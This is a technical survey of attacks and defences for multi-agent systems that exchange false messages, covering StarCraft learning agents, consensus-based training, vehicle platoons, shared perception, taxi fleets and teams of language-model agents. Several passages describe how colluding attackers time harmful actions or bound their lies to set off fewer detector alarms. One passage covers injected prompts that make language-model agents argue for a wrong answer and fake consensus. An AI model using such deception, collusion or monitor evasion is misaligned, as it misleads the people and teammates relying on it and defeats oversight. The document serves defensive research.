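### Attackers that share what they see

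Odd behaviour is easier to notice than an odd message. Xue and colleagues and Sun and colleagues both give this as a reason to study messages instead. Niu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *CAMA*, measured the trade-off between harm and exposure for groups of two to four compromised agents on four StarCraft maps. The attackers pool their observations through a shared network, then act in one of three ways:

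- Collective: all of them attack at every step.
- Disguised: they attack together, but only when a learned predictor rates the moment as valuable. Otherwise they follow the normal policy.
- Spied: each attacker decides for itself. Those that hold back behave normally and pass on what they see.

For comparison, Niu and colleagues adapted five earlier single-agent attacks so that several attackers could use them independently. A detector compared each agent's actions with normal behaviour, and exposure is the number of alarms the attackers set off per time step. The table gives the attacker's reward and then the exposure for tests with three attackers. The second column shows whichever independent attack earned the highest reward.

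| Map | Best independent attack | Collective | Disguised | Spied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1c3s6z vs 1c3s5z | 18.28 / 2.11 | 18.70 / 2.13 | 18.51 / 1.62 | 18.29 / 1.41 |
| 8m | 15.49 / 1.45 | 15.58 / 1.28 | 15.34 / 1.00 | 13.95 / 0.96 |
| MMM | 17.75 / 2.32 | 18.01 / 2.30 | 17.10 / 1.69 | 17.01 / 1.49 |
| 1c3s5z | 17.43 / 1.73 | 18.17 / 1.82 | 17.31 / 1.15 | 17.12 / 0.99 |

Letting attackers pool their observations added little harm. Across all maps and group sizes, the collective attack beat the best independent one by 0.07% to 6.47%. Adding attackers had a larger effect. On the 8m map, a third attacker raised the collective attack's reward by 14%.

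The clearer benefit of collusion was concealment. With three attackers, the disguised attack set off 23% to 34% fewer alarms than the best independent attack, and its reward was within 4% of that attack's on every map. On the MMM map, however, another independent method did better than the disguised attack on both reward (17.27) and exposure (1.50). On 8m, the spied attack was the hardest to detect but did less harm than all five independent attacks.

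These attackers take harmful actions but do not send false messages, so the results give only indirect evidence about coordinated lies. The results do bear on Xue and colleagues' assumption that malicious agents avoid communicating with one another in order to stay hidden. On the StarCraft maps, attackers that communicated could time their harmful actions and set off fewer alarms. However, the detector monitored their actions, and a defender that monitored communication might have noticed the extra messages.

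### Filters and attackers that adapt

Xue and colleagues trained a filter to recognise false messages, because nobody can write down what a learned message should look like. One network estimates the probability that each message is false, and another rewrites the suspect messages before the agents receive them. They trained the filter using labels that marked which messages were false, along with the original content of those messages.

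The filter worked well against the attacker it had trained on. In the traffic task, it restored the success rate to 96.4% with up to five cars and 93.2% with up to twenty. Xue and colleagues then froze the filter and let the attacker resume training. The attacker learned to write messages different from those the filter had learned to recognise, and in the predator task the team's return fell again, by about 30% without the penalty for failed catches and about 20% with it.

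They responded by treating the problem as a game. Each side repeatedly trained a new policy against a mixture of the other's earlier ones and added it to its own collection. The defender ended up with a random mixture of filters. In the predator and StarCraft tasks, this raised the expected return by 2% to 11% over a single filter. The result includes teams of four with two malicious agents, where two of the three messages each normal agent received were false. But the defender trained only against attackers that the training process had produced, and a new kind of attack might do better.

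### Outvoting the false messages

Sun and colleagues wanted a guarantee that holds for any false message, including one that no training process has produced. They let the attacker rewrite fewer than half of the messages that an agent receives, in any way it likes. Their defence, Ablated Message Ensemble, works as follows:

1. In training, with no attacker present, the agent learns a policy that reads only k messages, chosen at random at each step.
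2. In use, the agent runs a copy of this policy on every possible set of k incoming messages.
3. If it has to choose between separate actions, it takes the one with the most votes. If an action consists of continuous numbers, such as a steering angle and a speed, it takes the median of each number.

The guarantee comes from counting the copies that read no false message. Suppose an agent receives n messages, of which F are false, and let choose(a, b) be the number of ways to pick b items from a. For continuous actions, the condition is

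choose(n − F, k) > ½ × choose(n, k).

More than half of the copies then read only true messages, so the median stays within the range of those copies' outputs, however extreme the other outputs are.

With eight messages and k = 2, there are 28 pairs. If two messages are false, the six true ones form 15 pairs, which is more than half, so the guarantee holds. If three are false, the five true ones form only 10 pairs and the attacker could influence the other 18, so the guarantee no longer applies.

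| Messages read by each copy (k) | Copies | False messages covered, out of eight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 3 |
| 2 | 28 | 2 |
| 3 | 56 | 1 |
| 4 | 70 | 0 |

A copy of the policy that reads fewer messages is less likely to read a false one, but it also has less information. Sun and colleagues set k, the number of messages each copy reads, to the largest value that still protects against the number of attackers they expect.

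For discrete actions, the guarantee requires the winning action to have more votes than the number of copies that read any false message. That number is 13 when two of the eight messages are false and k = 2, so the winner needs at least 14 votes. If all 15 clean copies agree, their action meets this condition. If they split eight to seven, the attacker can give its 13 votes to a third action, which wins without meeting the condition. The agent can check the vote count at each step, so it knows when the guarantee does not apply.

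When the guarantee applies, it ensures only that at least one clean copy recommended the action. Suppose 13 clean copies recommend "drive on" and two recommend "brake". If the attacker makes its 13 copies vote for braking, braking wins by 15 to 13. The guarantee holds because two clean copies recommended braking, but the attacker still decided the outcome. W-MSR has the same limitation, since an adversary can steer the team to a value within the range of the honest agents' values.

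Another difficulty is that the median of safe actions may itself be unsafe. Sun and colleagues point out that if clean copies recommend 40 and 50 miles per hour, 45 is also safe. But if half the copies recommend steering left around an obstacle and half recommend steering right, the median may be straight ahead.

The main experiments used nine agents collecting food and ten distributors managing stock, with k = 2, and included an attacker trained to minimise one victim's reward. Teams without a defence lost much of their reward and sometimes did worse than agents that ignored all messages. Adversarial training, in which the team practises against an attacker, did not improve robustness. With the voting defence, reward under one or two false messages was close to the reward without an attack. Three false messages are more than the guarantee covers, but the defended team still did better than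 the others.

### Is an honest majority enough?

Sun and colleagues defend the limit of fewer than half by arguing that attacking each channel takes effort and that an attacker is unlikely to change most messages without being detected. This argument is more plausible for an agent with many neighbours. They assume that all agents hear one another. In a sparser network, the limit applies to each agent separately, like an F-local bound, so an agent that hears only two others cannot tolerate a single false message. An attacker who controls two agents in a team of twenty could send most of the messages that reach a victim with three neighbours. In Wu and colleagues' link attack, there is no honest majority because the attacker alters the combined message that each robot receives.

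Even when most messages are true, voting can fail if they don't support similar decisions. Sun and colleagues state that the method relies on honest messages containing overlapping information. Suppose only one of eight teammates has seen the target of a search. With k = 2, its message appears in seven of the 28 pairs, so the other 21 copies of the policy decide without it. They outvote the copies that received the target's location, as they would if that message were false.

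In experiments with teams of five, Yu and colleagues found that the voting defence gave some protection under attack but performed poorly when there was no attack. They attribute the poor performance to the loss of information that only one agent has. Their attacker replaces each message with a set probability. At a probability of 0.3, an agent with four incoming messages receives two or more false ones about 35% of the time. Sun and colleagues' guarantee does not cover those steps, which also put the defence at a disadvantage in the comparison.

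### Weighing each message against local evidence

Yu and colleagues propose an alternative they call active defence, in which each agent judges messages against its own observations. If an agent receives a message that the target is somewhere it has already searched and found nothing, it has reason to doubt the message.

The ADMAC system first scores each possible action from the agent's own observations and memory. It then calculates a separate set of scores from each message and multiplies them by a reliability weight between 0 and 1. The agent adds up all the scores and turns them into probabilities, so a low weight reduces a message's influence without removing it. A separate network sets the weights. It learns from examples in which a message counts as reliable if it favours the action the agent would have chosen without an attack, even if the message is false.

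ADMAC had the best overall results in the three tasks, against both random noise and gradient attacks. A version with a perfect reliability network did better still, so the defence is limited by how well the agent judges messages rather than by how it combines them.

A more basic limit, which Yu and colleagues acknowledge, is that the receiver has little to judge a message by when only the sender has the information it carries. The team needs these messages most. Voting discards a report that comes from only one agent, while active defence can take the report into account but cannot determine whether it is false.

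### Teams of language models

Agents built on language models exchange sentences, which have an agreed meaning. In *Defending LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems Against Cooperative Attacks with Sentence-Level Rectification*, Luo, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested teams of five agents on multiple-choice questions about general knowledge, common sense and logic. The agents discussed each question for three rounds over a tree-shaped network and then voted. An adversary had inserted instructions into the prompts of two agents, so that they argued for a wrong answer chosen in advance.

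In the cooperative version of the attack, each malicious agent reads what its ally said in the previous round. If a language model judges the ally's argument to be strong, the agent endorses it to create the appearance of consensus. Otherwise, the agent offers a new argument. The table shows the percentage of questions that the teams answered correctly, averaged over the three sets of 400 questions.

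| Model behind the agents | Independent attackers | Cooperating attackers | Cooperating attackers, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Plus | 59.4 | 56.2 | 80.6 |
| GPT-5-Nano | 29.5 | 17.9 | 60.2 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 18.1 | 16.9 | 67.9 |

Cooperation lowered the overall average from 35.67% to 30.33%, a drop of 5.34 percentage points. Luo and colleagues call this a relative drop of 5.34%, but the relative drop is about 15%. Nearly three quarters of the drop comes from GPT-5-Nano, and the effect on the other two models was small. None of the three was among the strongest models available in 2026, so the results may not hold for teams built on better ones.

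Several ideas from control also apply to these teams. Network structure still matters because each agent at the end of a tree has only one neighbour, and if that neighbour is malicious, it supplies every message the agent receives. Honest members also pass on lies, as they did in the line of averaging agents. Three honest agents that agree can outvote two malicious ones, but teams gave the attackers' chosen answer to 61.4% of the questions when the attackers acted independently and 67.2% when they cooperated. Some of those answers may have been honest mistakes, but with Qwen-Plus the share of correct answers also fell with each round of discussion. An honest majority at the start does not protect a vote taken after the attackers have had time to persuade honest agents.

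The filters transfer less well to language-model agents. W-MSR discards the highest and lowest values, but answers A to D have no order, so there are no extremes to discard. A language model also does not give each neighbour a fixed weight. How much a neighbour influences it depends on the argument and on who else seems to agree, and a malicious agent exploits this apparent agreement by endorsing its ally. No equivalent of the robustness theorems gives the number of such agents a given network will withstand.

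A receiver can check a sentence in a way that it cannot check a learned message. In Luo and colleagues' defence, a language model judges whether each sentence is true, rates its confidence in that judgement and writes a correction for any claim it considers false. If the confidence ratings of an agent's false sentences add up to more than a threshold, the system corrects the agent's statement before the others read it and excludes the agent from the final vote. The defence roughly doubled the text the models had to process. It identified more than 70% of the malicious agents in every setting, and most of the benefit came from the corrections.

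The defence works only if the adversary does not control the checker and the checker can judge the claims from general knowledge. It suits exam questions well, but it would not have helped the second drone in Huang and colleagues' simulation, because only the first drone had the values of the grid cells.

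## False reports while the team is still learning

A compromised agent can also send false reports during training. Some teams train without a central computer, and each member learns partly from what the others have learned so far, so a false report changes the policies themselves.

### Learning from private rewards

Figura, Kosaraju and Gupta (2021), in *Adversarial attacks in consensus-based multi-agent reinforcement learning*, studied an existing training method in which every agent sees the full state of the environment but only its own reward. The team wants to maximise the average of all the rewards, which no agent can observe. Each agent therefore keeps two estimates, one of the team's average reward and one of the value of each state, meaning the total reward the team can expect from there on, with later rewards counting for less. The adjustable numbers in these estimates are their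 parameters. One round of training works as follows:

1. Every agent acts, then observes the new state and its own reward.
2. It adds the estimated team reward to the discounted value of the new state and subtracts the value of the old one. If the result is positive, the action went better than expected, and the agent makes it more likely in future.
3. It adjusts both estimates slightly to fit its own reward.
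4. It sends the parameters of both estimates to its neighbours and replaces its own with a weighted average of those it holds and receives.

Suppose there is only one state, and four agents that all receive one another's messages earn constant rewards of 10, 12, 14 and 12. Agent i's reward estimate is then a single number x_i, and the agent sends x_i + a(r_i − x_i), where r_i is its reward and a is the step size. Each agent moves its estimate toward its own reward, and averaging combines these changes, so all four estimates settle at the true average of 12.

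Agent 4 can falsify either the reward it learns from or the parameters it shares. If it replaces its reward of 12 with 50 but otherwise follows the method, the estimates settle at 21.5. It can falsify its parameters by learning from a reward of 50 and ignoring what the others send. Its own estimate then goes to 50 and stays there. The other agents still learn from their own rewards, so their estimates settle lower, at 41.2 with a step size of 0.1 and at 48.9 with a step size of 0.01. Training methods with convergence proofs usually shrink the step size towards zero, and the other agents' estimates then approach 50.

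### One agent that ignores the rest

The adversary in Figura and colleagues' paper takes part in training as an ordinary member, except that it skips the averaging. It may also have altered its reward. They prove that the other agents end up optimising the adversary's objective, under these assumptions:

- There is exactly one adversary, and it sends the same parameters to all its neighbours. It is therefore malicious rather than Byzantine.
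- The network connects all the agents on average over time, and every weight in use is at least some fixed positive number.
- All agents build their estimates from the same features of the state and actions, and the estimates are linear in those features. No feature duplicates a combination of others, so each reward has only one best-fitting set of parameters.
- Rewards are bounded, and every policy keeps trying every action, so the team keeps visiting every state.
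- Step sizes shrink to zero, but slowly enough that their sum is infinite. The policies' steps shrink faster than the estimates' steps, so the policies are almost fixed while the estimates settle.

The argument has four steps. First, the adversary's estimates depend only on its own reward, so it learns as a single agent would and its parameters converge to those that best fit that reward. Second, averaging removes disagreement faster than the shrinking steps create it, so all the agents' parameters approach one another. Third, the adversary never moves towards the others, so their parameters must converge to its own. Fourth, every agent improves its policy using an estimate of team performance that measures only the adversary's reward. The policies therefore converge to a point that is locally optimal for the adversary, apart from the error in the linear estimates.

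The second and third steps are the constant-value attack with parameters in place of positions. The adversary's parameters change while it learns, but once they settle, the other agents' parameters drift to them, just as the averaging agents drifted to 50. The attack requires no knowledge of the other agents' rewards, policies or parameters. The adversary also does not have to work out which actions by the others would serve it, because they learn those actions through their own training.

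Figura and colleagues simulated five agents on a 6 × 6 grid, where every agent could communicate with every other. At each step, an agent lost one point for every cell between it and its target and another for every agent it collided with. Training lasted 200 episodes of up to 1,000 steps, and the agents used neural networks, which the proof does not cover. All five learned near-optimal policies when none was an adversary. When one was, it still learned to reach its target, but the other four performed poorly, and none of them finished at its target in the run that the paper illustrates.

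In this task, the adversary's reward depends on the other agents only through collisions, so its estimates gave them no reason to go to their own targets. That is enough to explain the failure. An adversary that alters its reward can do more damage. *Resilient Consensus-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (Figura, Lin and colleagues, 2021) included an adversary that trained the shared estimates on the negative of the other agents' average reward. Without a filter, the other agents learned to minimise their own returns.

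### Why trimming each parameter can fail

An obvious defence, applying the idea behind W-MSR to each parameter separately, can fail. In a small example from Figura and colleagues, three honest agents earn 1, 2 and 3 in state 0, and −3, −2 and −1 in state 1. The correct team averages are 2 and −2. Each agent estimates the reward as p + q × state, so the right parameters are p = 2 and q = −4. A Byzantine agent always sends p = 5 and q = −10. For each parameter, the honest agents discard the highest and lowest of the four values and average the rest. Their estimate for state 0 ends up above 3, which is more than any honest agent earns there.

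The trouble is that the filter discards different agents for different parameters. For p, it drops the Byzantine agent's high value and the lowest honest one, so p learns from the second and third agents. For q, it drops the Byzantine agent's low value and the highest honest one, so q learns from the first and second. If the two states are equally common, the result works out as follows:

- Only visits to state 1 change q, and they do so as if the reward there were −2.5. The estimate for state 1, which is p + q, therefore settles at −2.5.
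- In state 1, p learns as if the reward were −1.5, so every visit pushes it up by an error of 1.
- In state 0, p learns as if the reward were 2.5. This balances the upward push only when p is 3.5.

The final parameters are p = 3.5 and q = −6, which together fit none of the honest agents' rewards. Filtering each coordinate of a position can cause a similar problem, but here the error affects everything the agents learn afterwards.

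The same paper's remedy relies on the fact that an honest agent's learning step can only move its parameters along the current feature vector. The receiver projects each neighbour's parameters onto that direction, which reduces them to one number, an estimate of how far the neighbour's reward was from the prediction. It trims and averages these numbers, then takes one step of its own. A Byzantine agent can still send any vector, but only one number derived from it can affect the receiver's update. In the example, the estimates become 2.5 and −2.5. Both are within the range of honest rewards for their state, but neither is correct.

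If each honest agent has at most F Byzantine neighbours and the network is (2F+1)-robust, the honest agents' policies are guaranteed to converge near a local optimum for their own average reward. The proof also assumes that the Byzantine agents' policies eventually stop changing. In simulations with five agents, Figura and colleagues tested a greedy adversary like the one in the first paper, a faulty agent that sent constant parameters, and the adversary that trained on negated rewards. With F = 0, the honest agents did badly against all three, and with F = 1 they learned near-optimal policies. When no adversary was present, setting F = 1 had almost no effect on performance.

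### Harming a chosen teammate

An adversary may want to damage one agent instead of taking over the team. *Resilient Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning Using Medoid and Soft-medoid Based Aggregation* (Bhowmick, Shabbir and colleagues, 2022) studies agents that learn the same task in separate copies of the environment. The agents' actions do not affect one another, so an adversary can attack only through the parameters they share, which include those of both the policies and the value estimates.

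The adversary has white-box knowledge and trains a virtual agent on a harmful policy. It then alters what one of the target's neighbours sends so that the target's parameters move towards the virtual agent's. Suppose one of the target's parameters is 12, an honest neighbour sends 14, and the virtual agent's value is 2. The adversary wants to move the target a tenth of the way, to 11. The target averages its own value with its two neighbours', so the compromised neighbour has to send 3 × 11 − 12 − 14 = 7. If the target took the median instead, it would stay at 12. The adversary can influence a median only by making its own value the middle one, which limits how far it can push at each step.

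Bhowmick and colleagues propose replacing the average with the medoid, the vector in the collection with the smallest total distance to the others. The receiver picks one medoid for the value estimates and another for the policy, possibly from different agents, and adopts each whole rather than mixing numbers from several agents. If the three honest agents in the trimming example had each learned alone, they would send (1, −4), (2, −4) and (3, −4), and the Byzantine agent would send (5, −10). The medoid is (2, −4), which happens to be the correct answer. A variant called the soft-medoid averages all the vectors but gives much less weight to those far from the rest.

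They tested both rules with eight agents learning two simulated control tasks, a running robot and an inverted pendulum. One attack was designed against averaging and the other against the median, and each made its target perform poorly. The soft-medoid earned the highest average reward with and without attacks, but the plain medoid's performance deteriorated under attack. Neither attack was designed for the medoid or soft-medoid, so the results are weak evidence of how either rule would perform against an adversary that knows the team uses it. Such an adversary could send parameters that are close to the middle but slightly wrong, and a receiver that picked them as the medoid would adopt them entirely.

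The paper also proves that an agent's parameters stay bounded if most of the vectors it combines, including its own, are honest, although bounded parameters can still produce a bad policy. Four of the eight agents in the test network had only one neighbour, so each of them would have no honest majority if its neighbour were compromised.

### Exact recovery when only the messages are false

*Fully Byzantine-Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lee and Panagou, 2026) gives the strongest guarantee from that year. Under its method, FRAC-MARL, the reward and value estimates converge to exactly the values they would have reached without an attack, and the policies converge to the same kind of local optimum as in attack-free training. But the guarantee assumes that every agent is honest and that the adversary attacks only the communication links, altering at most F transmissions per time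 step.

Each agent sends its parameters to its neighbours, which pass them on once. A receiver therefore gets several copies of the same agent's parameters by different routes, and accepts them only if enough copies match. For F = 1, the method can require two matching copies. Every pair of agents must then have either at least three routes of one or two links between them or none, because three routes deliver at least two true copies, and where there are no routes the attacker can forge only one copy, which is too few to be accepted.

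Having either three routes or none matters because, with one or two, an attack could make one agent accept another's parameters but not the reverse. The averaging would then favour some agents' rewards over others'. *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Multi-Agent Q-Learning* (Lee and Panagou, 2026), a companion paper on agents that exchange value estimates for each state and action, explains that filters which discard extreme values have the same defect. One agent may discard a neighbour's value while the neighbour keeps the value it receives in return.

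A designer can meet the condition for F = 1 by linking three central agents to every other agent. The number of operations needed to check an existing network grows with the cube of the team's size, whereas no efficient test for (2F+1)-robustness is known. Every agent also relays all its neighbours' parameters, which adds communication.

Lee and Panagou trained ten simulated agents to form a circle around a landmark while an attacker altered one or two links. FRAC-MARL matched the reward of training without an attack. Plain averaging, trimming each parameter and a later version of the projection method all ended with lower rewards. The agents again used neural networks, which the proof does not cover.

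FRAC-MARL would not stop the adversary in the 2021 attack, because it sends the same false parameters to everyone and all the relayed copies match. Lee and Panagou cite a 2024 proof by Hairi and colleagues that exact learning is generally impossible when agents themselves are Byzantine. The one-number example suggests why. The correct answer is the team average of 21.5 if agent 4 really earns 50, but the honest agents' average of 12 if it only pretends to. Agent 4 can send the same numbers in both cases, so no filter can give the right answer in both. The methods that Lee and Panagou review for compromised agents guarantee convergence only to a neighbourhood of the attack-free result, and the size of that neighbourhood is hard to determine.

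### Attacks before and after deployment

An adversary that attacks finished policies has to reach the team during the mission. One that attacks training has to take part in the exchange of parameters, possibly in a simulator long before any robot moves, and can then leave. Attacking training does not necessarily require more knowledge than attacking finished policies. The adversary that skips the averaging needs only its own reward and the shared learning method, while Bhowmick and colleagues' adversary needs the network, the learning settings and the other agents' current parameters.

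False messages to a finished policy stop affecting its decisions once they stop arriving, unless the policy keeps a memory of them, although a collision they caused cannot be undone. The effects of false parameters remain in the policies, and copying those policies to other robots spreads the damage. Honest agents can recover if they continue training without the adversary, but if training has ended, nothing corrects their policies. In the one-number example with a step size of 0.01, the remaining agents' error halves about every 69 steps. Recovery is slower if the step size has already shrunk, and the policies must also improve again.

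Where an audit would have to look also depends on when the attack happened. After an attack on finished policies, the policies are still sound, and the evidence is in the messages sent during the mission. After an attack on training, a test of the policies may show that the honest agents earn little reward, as it would have on the grid, but it does not identify the compromised agent. The agents' estimates also agree, which makes the training look successful.

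An auditor could use saved training messages to catch an agent that ignored its neighbours. In the one-number example with a step size of 0.01, an honest agent would send 50 at the end only if its reward were about 160, so an auditor who knew that no reward exceeds 20 would catch agent 4. If agent 4 had instead altered its reward to a plausible 18 and then followed the method, its messages would look honest. To catch it, the auditor would have to recompute its true reward from the recorded states and actions, which would be possible only if agent 4's reward function were no longer private.

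## False reports in vehicles, robot fleets and traffic signals

The models so far mostly treat a report as a number the adversary can set freely. In a working system, a report usually describes something that others can partly check, such as the distance to a car or whether a taxi collected its passenger. The harm a false report can do therefore depends on whether the receivers check it and act on the result.

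| Application | What agents report | Who could falsify it | What limits the lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle platoon | Position, speed, acceleration | A member, or someone who has taken it over | The follower's radar, and what a car can physically do |
| Shared perception | Detected objects, or learned features of a scene | A nearby vehicle with valid keys | Other vehicles' views of the same place |
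| Robot or taxi fleet | Location | A registered vehicle, or someone spoofing its satellite signals | An independent position fix, and completed jobs |
| Traffic signals | Queues at a junction | Someone who controls the signal or its detectors | Traffic counts at neighbouring junctions |

### Vehicle platoons

A platoon is a line of vehicles that drive close together, with each follower automatically adjusting to the others. Adaptive cruise control (ACC) measures the distance to the vehicle ahead with radar, LiDAR (a laser scanner) or a camera. Cooperative adaptive cruise control (CACC) also uses the speeds and accelerations that other vehicles broadcast, so a follower can start braking before the gap has visibly changed. If vehicles try to hold a fixed distance with ACC alone, small spacing errors grow from one vehicle to the next. CACC can prevent this, so it allows much shorter gaps.

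A simple CACC rule for a follower is

acceleration = a_r + k_v (v_r − v) + k_p (g − d).

Here a_r and v_r are the acceleration and speed that the vehicle ahead reports, v is the follower's speed, g is the gap its radar measures, and d is the desired gap. The constants k_v and k_p set how strongly the follower reacts.

Suppose k_v is 1 per second and k_p is 0.2 per second squared. The vehicle ahead drives at a steady speed but reports that it is accelerating at 1 m/s². The follower closes in until the radar term cancels the false acceleration, leaving the gap 1/0.2 = 5 metres too short. Overstating the speed by 1 m/s has the same effect. The radar therefore keeps the error bounded, but the vehicles touch if the desired gap is only 5 metres. A false position has no effect under this rule because the follower measures the gap itself. If it calculated the gap from reported positions, the whole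 error would enter its control input, as in the rogue-member attack that *A CAD Framework for Simulation of Network Level Attack on Platoons* (2022) describes.

An early systematic comparison comes from van der Heijden, Lukaseder and Kargl (2017), in *Analyzing Attacks on Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control (CACC)*. They simulated platoons of eight vehicles in which one follower was compromised and held valid keys. They excluded the leader because whoever controls it controls the platoon anyway. The three controllers they tested rely on broadcasts to different degrees:

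- The constant-spacing controller combines a measured distance with the reported speeds and accelerations of the leader and the vehicle ahead.
- The second controller predicts the acceleration of the vehicle ahead if reports stop arriving.
- The consensus controller uses the reported position, speed and acceleration of every vehicle and keeps larger gaps.

Van der Heijden and colleagues tested vehicle controllers against an attacker that broadcast a constant false speed or acceleration, or a false position whose error grew by 3 to 11 metres per second. They measured the speed difference at impact if vehicles crashed, and the loss of stability if there was no crash. Some controllers were significantly more resilient than others, but false data or jamming could disrupt each of them.

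Some of the values were deliberately extreme, to find the most harm an attack could do. A receiver could reject a reported acceleration of −30 m/s², because no ordinary car can brake at about three times the acceleration due to gravity. A false report of 1 m/s² is harder to reject at first. But after 10 seconds the vehicle should be going 10 m/s faster, so the adversary also has to falsify the vehicle's speed, which the follower can check with its own speedometer and radar.

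*Assessing Cybersecurity Risks and Traffic Impact in Connected Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports a simulated collision in a platoon of cars. From 10 seconds into the run, the fifth car received messages that placed the three vehicles it was following 80 metres farther ahead than they were. It sped up and hit the fourth car 53 seconds later. A range sensor that could override the messages should have prevented this, since the fourth car was directly in front. In a second attack, the messages understated the speed of the vehicles ahead, reporting a tenth of the true value. The fifth car slowed down, and the sixth reached the same point on the road 3.87 seconds late. Whether a false report causes a crash or only a delay can therefore depend on whether it makes the car speed up or slow down.

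One defence is to compare what the vehicle ahead reports with how it moves, and to switch to adaptive cruise control (ACC) if the two don't match. But ACC needs a larger gap. Van der Heijden and colleagues cite a study in which ACC was stable only with a gap of at least 2.2 seconds, which is about 61 metres at 100 km/h. Their own constant-spacing platoons kept gaps of 5 to 20 metres, so a follower that switches at that distance is already too close for ACC.

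In *Distributed Attack-Resilient Platooning Against False Data Injection* (2024), the vehicles detect false data, disable the affected channel, and then rearrange the platoon so that the compromised vehicle is last and has no follower to mislead.

Compromised vehicles can also cause a crash from inside a platoon without sending false reports. *Conceptualizing and Modeling Communication-Based Cyberattacks on Automated Vehicles* (2025) simulates two adjacent compromised vehicles that hold their speed regardless of the traffic. A collision followed after about 16 seconds with combustion engines and 20 seconds with electric vehicles, and checking broadcasts would not have prevented it.

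Gaber, Wahid and colleagues (2026), in *Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions*, simulated false messages in general traffic. Their 76 attacks, in nine groups, covered false positions and speeds, replays, invented vehicles and false emergency-braking warnings. Of the 1,870 vehicles in the simulated hour, 374 were attackers and 150 others could change speed in response to messages. All nine groups led to requests for a change of speed. In one recorded sequence, a vehicle reacted to a false message and then truthfully broadcast its new movement, which influenced a second vehicle. Like the far agent in the line of averaging agents, the second vehicle responded to an attack without receiving a false message.

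The simulation also turned off the traffic simulator's check for a safe following speed whenever a vehicle was obeying a message. This makes the effect of messages easier to see but removes the protection that a working radar would give, so collision counts would probably overstate the danger to cars with working radar.

### Shared perception

Vehicles can also share what their sensors detect, so one car can get information about a pedestrian hidden behind another car. They may send a list of detected objects or the intermediate output of a neural network, known as features. Features carry more information than a list, but a person cannot read them.

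*Adversarial Attacks On Multi-Agent Communication* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) studies vehicles that share false features. Each vehicle turns its LiDAR scan into a grid of numbers, called features, and broadcasts it. The receiver aligns the grids with its own position, combines them and draws boxes around the objects it detects. The attacker knows the receiver's neural network and uses gradients to change each number it sends by at most 0.1. It tries to hide real objects, create false ones and shift the boxes. Random changes of the same size had no effect.

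The score in the table is average precision, which is higher when a detector finds more of the real objects and reports fewer false ones. A perfect score is 100, and a predicted box counts as correct only if it overlaps closely with the true one. Each group contains one attacker.

| Vehicles in the group | No attack | Attack, averaging the features | Attack, taking the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82.2 | 7.6 | 12.8 |
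| 4 | 89.9 | 52.3 | 67.7 |
| 6 | 92.9 | 76.2 | 86.3 |

A single attacker does less harm in a larger group because its features have less weight when the group's features are combined. Taking the median gives extra protection, but it lowers the score by about two points in a group of six when there is no attack.

More attackers reverse much of this benefit, especially if they work together. In a group of six using averaging, two attackers lowered the score to 64.0 when each planned alone and to 54.5 when they calculated their changes jointly. With three attackers, the scores were 51.6 and 35.1. Group size also mattered. When half the group was malicious and coordinated, the score was 7.6 with two vehicles, 28.3 with four and 35.1 with six, so extra honest views helped even when an equal number of attackers joined.

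An attacker without the receiver's network did much less harm. Tu and colleagues trained a substitute network for the same task and used it to build the attack, which lowered the two-vehicle score only from 82.2 to 81.3. The effect was small because two networks can encode the same scene in very different numbers. When the attacker also eavesdropped on real features and trained the substitute to produce similar ones, the score fell to 72.5.

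Training the receiver against the attack almost removed the attack's effect, provided the training included enough attackers. When three attacked, a group of four trained against one attacker scored 75.3, compared with 88.5 for a group trained against three. Training against too many attackers did little harm, since the group trained against three still scored 89.5 when only one attacked. Overestimating the number of attackers is riskier for a W-MSR team, because setting F too high can prevent agreement.

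Later work on fabricated perception data includes false object lists, which are easier to check than features. Gaber and colleagues describe a framework by Zhang and colleagues with six attacks on the reported positions and speeds of objects. The resulting warnings can make a simulated car brake at a junction. Gaber and colleagues also describe MISO-V, which detects a "ghost" vehicle, present only in false messages, by comparing the messages with what neighbouring vehicles observe. At a simulated T-junction, rejecting the ghost changed the tested car's decision.

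An honest vehicle can easily expose a ghost if it can see the place where the ghost is supposed to be. If only the attacker can see that place, no other vehicle can contradict the report, and vehicles share perception mainly to learn about places they can't see themselves.

### Robot and taxi fleets

A dispatcher that gives each job to a nearby free vehicle relies on the locations vehicles report. A vehicle that falsely claims to be at the pickup point appears to be zero minutes away, so no honest vehicle can appear closer. If it then ignores the job, the passenger waits until the dispatcher sends another vehicle or the request expires.

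Francos, Garces and colleagues (2025), in *Operational Reliability of Deadline-Constrained Task Assignment*, simulated this attack on a road map of central San Francisco, with demand based on real taxi records. The attackers could claim to be anywhere. They had one of three levels of knowledge: only the waiting requests, also the other attackers' positions and targets, or also the honest vehicles' positions and the dispatcher's method. The study compared three methods of dispatch:

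- Greedy: each free vehicle in turn takes the nearest unassigned request and keeps it until pickup or expiry.
- Fixed matching: the dispatcher matches free vehicles to requests so as to minimise total travel, then keeps those assignments.
- Repeated matching: the dispatcher recalculates the matching every minute and can reassign any request that nobody has picked up.

The two matching methods had 35 honest vehicles, the smallest number that can handle the demand of about one request a minute, according to a queueing theory estimate. The greedy method had 50. Attackers joined these fleets without replacing honest vehicles, so the harm came from the requests they captured, not from a loss of honest vehicles.

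Attackers with full knowledge generally did the most damage. Repeated matching was especially vulnerable to well-informed attackers, because they could send a new false report each minute and turn an honest vehicle away from a passenger it was about to reach. Under the other two methods, an attacker could block a request until it expired but could not keep redirecting honest vehicles.

A fleet can fail its passengers without its queue growing, because unanswered requests expire. If one request arrives every minute and each expires after 30 minutes, the queue levels off at about 30 even if no vehicle ever collects anyone. Francos and colleagues therefore add all past cancellations to the current queue and call a fleet stable only if the long-run average of this total stays finite. This test is strict. A fleet that loses one passenger a month forever would be "unstable" in this sense, even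 though it can still give most passengers good service.

#### Attackers that limit the lie

In August 2026 the same group published a study of attackers that try to avoid detection by a monitor, Francos, Garces and colleagues (2026), in *Trust-Aware Sequential Decision Making and Rollout Planning for Resilient Multi-Robot Systems*. Each attacker may misstate its location by at most a set distance, usually 10% or 50% of the longest shortest route on the map. The attackers know the routing policy, the waiting requests and the honest vehicles' positions. Every minute they coordinate as follows:

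1. They list the requests that an honest vehicle could still reach in time.
2. They rule out any target whose pickup point is too far from an attacker's true position.
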